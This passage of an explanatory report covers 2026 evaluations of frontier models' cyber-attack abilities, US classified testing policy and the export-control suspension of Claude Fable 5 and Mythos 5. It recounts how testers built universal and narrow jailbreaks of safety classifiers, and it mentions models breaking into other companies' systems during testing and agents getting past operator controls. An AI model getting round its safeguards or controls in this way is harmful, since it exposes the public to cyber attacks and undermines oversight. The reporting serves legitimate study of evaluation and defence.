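| GPT-5.5, May | – | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
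| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The changes in the expert-level scores are small. All the percentages fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts in total. If that was the setup, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, and GPT-5.5 from 70 to 75. Rerunning or regrading the attempts at a single task could explain either change. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 led by three successes, while the system card put the margin of error on its own score at about 16 percentage points either way. That lead is too small to show that either model was better at these tasks.

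American testers saw a smaller improvement. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag tasks and on a test of finding flaws, but its specialists, working with the model by hand, noticed only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February. The testing company Irregular reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.4.

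The two companies released their models very differently. OpenAI let anyone use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, relying on filters and monitoring to stop dangerous cyber requests, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration error. The public already had access to the model when AISI published these findings.

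AISI's April results described an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer, stronger version as the one Anthropic gave Glasswing members on 7 April, so the first published screening tested a weaker model than those partners received. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change the assessment as much as a new release can.

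### What ten attempts can establish

Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a doubling, but ten attempts leave a great deal of room for luck. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the interval runs between the two values of

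(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 3 of 10 the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 of 10 it is 31 to 83 per cent. The two overlap between 31 and 60 per cent. If both versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least this wide would still appear more than a third of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples).

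GPT-5.5's scores of 1, 2 and 3 out of 10 are even easier to explain. The interval for a single success is 2 to 40 per cent, which includes the other two results. AISI may have tested slightly different versions or made new attempts, but chance could produce the same differences. For the same reason, the table can't show that the earlier Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at this range.

The average number of steps is a better guide because it also counts progress in failed attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps. The stronger evidence that the newer version had improved is that it completed Cooling Tower three times, when no other model had completed it.

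Small samples are less of a problem when testing whether a model can do something at all, because one complete run shows that it can. An attacker who can retry does not need a high success rate either, but in a real network the failed attempts might alert someone and end the attack.

More tokens would probably have raised some of the scores. AISI found that the earlier Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at the token limit. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a low score and the newer Mythos Preview at a high but not perfect one. A shortage of tokens therefore probably didn't cause the newer version's failed runs.

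### The longest tasks become too easy

The tasks that AISI used to calculate time horizons were also too easy to measure the limits of the same two models. The newer Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which take an expert eight to 12 hours, on every attempt within the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

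Without failures on these tasks, AISI could not tell at what task length the models would begin to fail. A model that began to fail at 15-hour tasks and one that could manage 150-hour tasks would get the same results. AISI could therefore say with some confidence that both models' horizons were well above the trend, but its upper estimates were very uncertain. It could not tell whether the models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's software tasks gave little sign of a break from the trend. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time AISI calculated from METR's data only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.

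The models scored near-perfectly on long tasks but could not do everything in the suite. GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks, even with 50 million tokens, so it must have been failing on tasks that take people less than eight hours. AISI has noted that models find some quick human tasks hard and some slow ones easy, so sorting tasks by human working time does not capture these weaknesses well. Adding longer tasks would make the curve measurable again, but timing them is expensive because experts need days to complete each one.

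AISI responded by planning harder ranges with active defences. It had already concluded in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### The alarm and the sceptics

Anthropic warned that the spread of such models could severely damage economies, public safety and national security, and it had been discussing Mythos Preview with US officials before the announcement. JPMorganChase joined the project from the start. In Britain, AISI and the NCSC published joint advice for defenders, and the government was preparing for a possible "vulnerability patch wave", in which organisations would have to install many fixes quickly. When GPT-5.5 appeared, Axios questioned how much time officials and critical infrastructure operators had left to strengthen their defences.

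Many security experts thought the alarm was excessive. Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on security, called the affair marketing hype. The sceptics' arguments are about both AISI's simulated attack and Anthropic's claims about finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

AISI acknowledged the main weakness of the simulated attack, the lack of defenders, and claimed success only against small, weakly defended networks. Results for GPT-5.5 suggest that defences would have hindered such a model but not stopped it altogether. In Irregular's tests of single skills, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 54 per cent of those that required it to evade detection. One of OpenAI's simulated networks temporarily locks out an intruder who triggers too many defences. GPT-5.5 got through it at least once in 16 attempts,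 but its two predecessors had failed to.

The sceptics are also right that The Last Ones leaves out the work of getting into a network, and the attacks it tests do not threaten a company that keeps intruders out. But many companies fail to keep them out, and if Anthropic's account is accurate, the same model could also build exploits for unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI's ranges did not test the two abilities together. Ordinary precautions would remove most of the weaknesses inside The Last Ones, so AISI advised organisations to install updates, restrict access and keep good logs.

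The security company AISLE raised a more serious challenge, arguing that much cheaper models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort showed eight small or inexpensive models the relevant pieces of code for two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained the subtler flaw, which had gone unnoticed in OpenBSD for 27 years.

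The test gave the models a large head start by telling them where to look, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole projects. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, recounts that the security company Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the files that contained the two flaws, but not the exact place, and none of them found either one. The cheap models also raised many false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and only one correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone. Fort argues that a well-designed system around the models can narrow the search and filter out the mistakes. That is plausible, and AISLE later used such a system with cheaper models to rediscover the FreeBSD flaw. But Fort did not ask the models to build working exploits, the ability that had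 worried Anthropic most.

Mythos Preview had mixed results on real software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had the model search its code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg called the publicity around it "an amazingly successful marketing stunt." Other AI tools had already searched curl many times, and few programs get as much scrutiny. In Firefox, a far larger program, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them.

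These counts show that the model was useful, but not how much better it was than its predecessors. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Glasswing had also paid for far more searching than usual, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws largely because it raised fewer false alarms and was a better judge of which flaws were serious. That still saves defenders a lot of work, since people have to check what a model reports.

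The evidence for a jump in the ability to build exploits is much stronger, and some of it comes from outside Anthropic. On ExploitBench, a test with 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 for one or two. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure this skill, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

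This helps explain why people disagreed about whether the two models were equal. AISI's April figures, which showed them level, came from the weaker checkpoint, and several popular tests had become too easy to separate them. For most cyber work, GPT-5.5 may even have been the better choice because it cost less to run, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at turning flaws into working attacks.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make its model sound formidable. It was selling access to the model, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written once the free credits ran out. Some critics suspected that it lacked the computing power to serve the public and was presenting a shortage as caution. The Decoder also raised this possibility. These motives are a good reason to discount the claims that nobody outside the company could check in April, especially those about thousands of unpublished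 flaws. They have no bearing on AISI's results or on ExploitBench. The critics also had interests of their own. AISLE sells a competing product for finding flaws, and Schneier, who cited its research as his main evidence, advises the company.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, a leading model following the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits about seven months later, near the short end of Anthropic's forecast. Withholding the model could then give defenders until roughly November 2026 to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

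## May to September 2026: the United States sets up classified testing

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI. After revoking Biden's order, Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws on AI, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. CAISI kept testing models under its agreements with developers, but the White House had no review process of its own.

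In April, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided alone who could use their newest models. Gold reported for CNN, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed governments, banks and utilities, and that by early May the White House was looking for experts to advise it on a possible formal review.

The administration still objected to AI regulation in general, but it treated hacking ability as a matter of national security, which gave it a reason to act. It also kept the new reviews voluntary, at least officially.

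### The agreements of 5 May

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from five leading American developers.

The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its public release and do other research with the developer. They also allow tests in classified settings, often on versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other parts of the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST described the aim as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and its announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

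By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. NIST gave only this total, which may include tests of models already on the market.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the large technology companies. She thought the new partnerships might give CAISI more resources.

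### The draft that Trump did not sign

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR cites reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, had raised concerns.

The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to selected partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. If the cyber time horizon of the leading models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90. A developer that held a model back for 90 days could therefore lose much of its lead to a competitor that did not take part.

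The other significant change BGR noted was that the government would consult NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered the two versions practically the same apart from the shorter window.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with testing and early access. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark and a framework for using it. CISA protects the government's civilian networks.

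Under Section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still fall below it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

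The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and Department of War officials. NIST is not on that list, although the agencies must consult it on the benchmark and the overall framework. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models have crossed it, or does both. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) interprets it as giving the director the final decision on each model.

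Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework. Under clause (i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. Because the threshold is secret, developers may have no way of knowing in advance whether their model will meet it, as Ropes & Gray pointed out.

Clause (ii) lets developers offer the government up to 30 days with a covered model before any "other trusted partners" receive it. The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Several news reports shortened this to 30 days before release, which readers would naturally take to mean public release rather than release to partners. These reports include Gold (2026), *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, and Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

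The government can have a model for well over 30 days before the public does, because the 30 days run only until the developer's partners get it. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and its partners get it on 1 October. If the partners then spend six weeks using it to find and fix flaws, the public gets it in mid-November, more than ten weeks after the government did. The order doesn't say how long the partners' period should last, or how the 30 days apply when a developer plans to release a model to everyone at once. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers the government one week is still within the order's terms.

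Under clause (iii), the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had tried to do something similar with Project Glasswing, but it picked its own partners. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements. Being left out could hurt a company, since its competitors might get the most capable models weeks earlier.

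Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval. A writer for Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But the clause limits only section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force two Anthropic models offline.

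Another general provision prevents anyone from suing the government on the basis of the order. The order's promise of protection is therefore not enforceable in court, and a developer worried about leaks would have to negotiate its own confidentiality agreement.

### What each agency does

The testing in section 3 is part of a wider plan to strengthen American computer systems, and the order divides the work among several bodies.

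| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA, an intelligence agency in the Department of War | Helps develop the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination on covered models |
| CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security | Helps develop the benchmark and framework; directs the defence of civilian federal systems; helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools |
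| Treasury | Helps develop the benchmark and framework; sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises on the benchmark, the framework and the determination |
| CAISI, part of NIST | None by name; the agencies consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director |

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. CISA's help for hospitals, banks and utilities can include access to covered frontier models. The designation delays a model's wider release, but it can also let a rural hospital's security staff use the model. The order thus treats these models as useful for defence as well as dangerous.

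CAISI and the NSA have different reasons for testing. A standards body such as NIST develops measurement methods that other people can repeat and criticise. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, so that American businesses could compare them with American models. An intelligence agency mainly produces judgments for officials, and it can use secret information, such as which foreign groups are looking for a certain kind of flaw.

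Hickok acknowledged that keeping the tests secret stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of models' training data, as it does for AISI's private exercises.

Outsiders cannot check a classified test, and its result can depend heavily on details such as the token budget. In AISI's mid-2026 analysis, a larger budget raised the leading models' time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. If the NSA had set its threshold at eight hours, these models would have been covered only at the larger budget. Nobody outside the process knows whether the NSA's threshold uses time horizons or how much computing its testers allow.

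The NSA may also want the models for itself. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June that parts of the agency had lost access to one of the two models that the export-control order covered. A Semafor columnist argued that the real purpose of the reviews was to give the government a head start, including in offensive hacking. That would be a legitimate aim for an intelligence agency, but it differs from deciding whether a model is safe to release. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might prefer not to disclose some of the flaws a model finds, but the software's makers need to know about all of them.

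Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray warned that handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in the developer's home country.

The government can involve both the NSA and CAISI. NSA specialists helped interpret the US institute's test of o1 in 2024, and the TRAINS Taskforce exists for the same kind of cooperation. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it.

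### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote in response to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to the report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the order.

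The report describes a struggle inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a larger part in evaluating models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. CAISI had been in a weak position since April, when the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign a few days into the job. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. Sacks worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new models.

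The details are specific, but the newspaper attributes them to several anonymous people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but in the comments the newspaper printed, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt. Budd's letter is not independent confirmation, because its only source for the halt is the same article. On this evidence the halt probably happened, but its length and exact scope are unclear.

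CAISI continued to publish some guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get past their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA as joint publishers. CAISI had by then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The practices advise developers on running tests safely. They include no assessments of particular models, the kind of publication that officials had reportedly stopped.

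### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers first

The government started to control access to models before it had finished the framework. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. A source told Gold that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model on a par with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He added that the company had told officials it did not want this arrangement in the long term.

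OpenAI released the model to the approved partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The order gave the government no power to withhold such clearance.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only, because every developer had just seen the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, has no direct evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and relies mostly on the fact that the request came about two weeks after that order. OpenAI also had another reason to agree, since it saw the limited launch as a way to reach a public one. Even so, it could hardly ignore the possibility of an export-control order, and Altman publicly called the change of plan "bad news".

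The companies could not be sure who was in charge. The White House made the request to OpenAI, the Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic, and the June order gave the main decision to the NSA.

### The framework of August

The administration met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised the voluntary tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. The official did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results.

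Officials briefed companies at the White House the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details. Developers outside the meeting therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a review before they knew its terms.

Reports published on 5 August conflicted over whether the reviews would cover open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper open models would be exempt. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering including them. Both could be true if the first version left open models out and officials were already considering a change. An exemption would matter more over time because open-weight models would match the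 closed models of June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027 if they stay four to seven months behind.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 1 September, the non-profit group Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies to obtain the text. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the rules of the process and the names of the participants, not the classified benchmark. It also cited a White House official who had acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but said officials were not going to "broadcast" it.

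On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. It had to provide an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. The government identified this draft as the record covering its legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

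The government withheld the framework partly under the freedom of information exemption for properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have been mistaken or referring to only part of it. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds, and the framework was still secret.

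The government had not publicly identified any covered frontier model by that time either. The best clue is in the other 28 records, which are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners that could use "a covered model" before its release. Officials were therefore applying the label, or something close to it, more than a month before they finished the framework. The earliest message dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, so it may concern that model. It may equally concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government was also allowing to return to a limited group of partners in late June. In either case, the message would not prove that the NSA director had formally designated the model.

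In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could have to wait for American permission before testing an American model.

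## June 2026: a US order takes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing with its cyber safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the safeguards in place. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either product, and Anthropic shut both down for all customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

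### One model with and without safeguards

Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two stages. A quick check of the model's internal activity covers all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead in most products. In tests on a set of Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed, Fable 5 without its safeguards built a working exploit in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8.

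AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found them about as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI also used a new range called "Doing Life", which adds antivirus software and other basic protections but still has no active defenders. No model had completed all 23 steps, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than any other. Offering a model this capable to everyone was safe only if the safeguards worked.

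### Testing the safeguards before launch

To test the safeguards, Anthropic built attack tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if testers could not get Fable 5 to do one, the safeguards were probably the reason.

Testers also want to know how much a jailbreak unlocks. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one specific thing it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for most or all forbidden cyber tasks, so an attacker can use it for many attacks without finding a new bypass each time. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though it did not expect them to be perfect.

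| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts; two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions; no jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Several narrow jailbreaks, including one for a Firefox exploit; none universal |
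| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | Partial jailbreak; testing unfinished at launch |

The most worrying result came from AISI, whose testers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

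The bounty results looked more reassuring partly because they counted only completed tasks. The bounties also relied on many people working mostly by hand, so they are weak evidence of what one specialist team can do. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. AISI's testers developed their own jailbreaks and succeeded within hours. AISI warned that its timings were a poor guide to how Fable 5 compared with other models, because the testing period was short and the methods were new.

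The US government had also tested the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government did not object.

### Amazon's report

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way around its safeguards, and that the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

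*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the problem. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government asked for feedback, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

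Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 pm call to take both products down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Officials later accused Anthropic of recklessness, and one source familiar with the government's thinking said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's side denies ever refusing to fix anything.

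Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the administration had approved. One of the additional organisations was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

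### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm. It required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

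The ban covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both products for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

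The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives the model's answers but not its parameters or code, and the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on similar grounds.

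In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau that administers export controls, defended the directive in Congress. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the directive, and said they did not need to.

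### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agreed that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards, but disagreed about how much the bypass would help an attacker. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the government's view that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If that was right, anyone with a Fable 5 subscription might have been able to use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

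Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

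Comparing models is a sensible test, because a bypass adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. To check the officials' claim, testers would need to try the bypass on tasks that weaker models cannot do, such as the harder Firefox exploits. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but it did not publish results for such tasks.

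After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

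If the first score is zero, the whole rating is zero, so Amazon's bypass would rate 0 by Anthropic's account, however easy it was to use. By the officials' account, its first score would be high. The two sides could use the scale to state their disagreement precisely, but settling it would still require the missing tests.

The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. The dates, the launch-day test results and the terms of the directive are well documented. Amazon has not published its report and declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Administration officials made the claim about full cyber abilities but gave no technical evidence for it in public.

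Anthropic also overstated its case in places. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the potential jailbreaks disclosed to the company had produced only harmless answers or minor findings. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's interim result, published three days earlier, that its jailbreaks sometimes enabled several steps of malicious activity. Anthropic may have been referring only to reports it received after the launch, or it may have judged that AISI's jailbreaks gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models.

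### The models return in stages

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

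Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than the classifiers.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both products, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

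CAISI has not published this assessment, and officials had reportedly told it earlier that month to stop publishing such findings. If Anthropic described the assessment accurately, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the government issued the directive. That seems at odds with Kessler's testimony, in which he named CAISI as the source of the government's risk assessments. CAISI may have reached its opinion only after the directive, or officials may have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for a model this capable.

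In the settlement, which also included the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, allows the department to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic described its wider cooperation as voluntary, but the letter put pressure on the company to carry it out.

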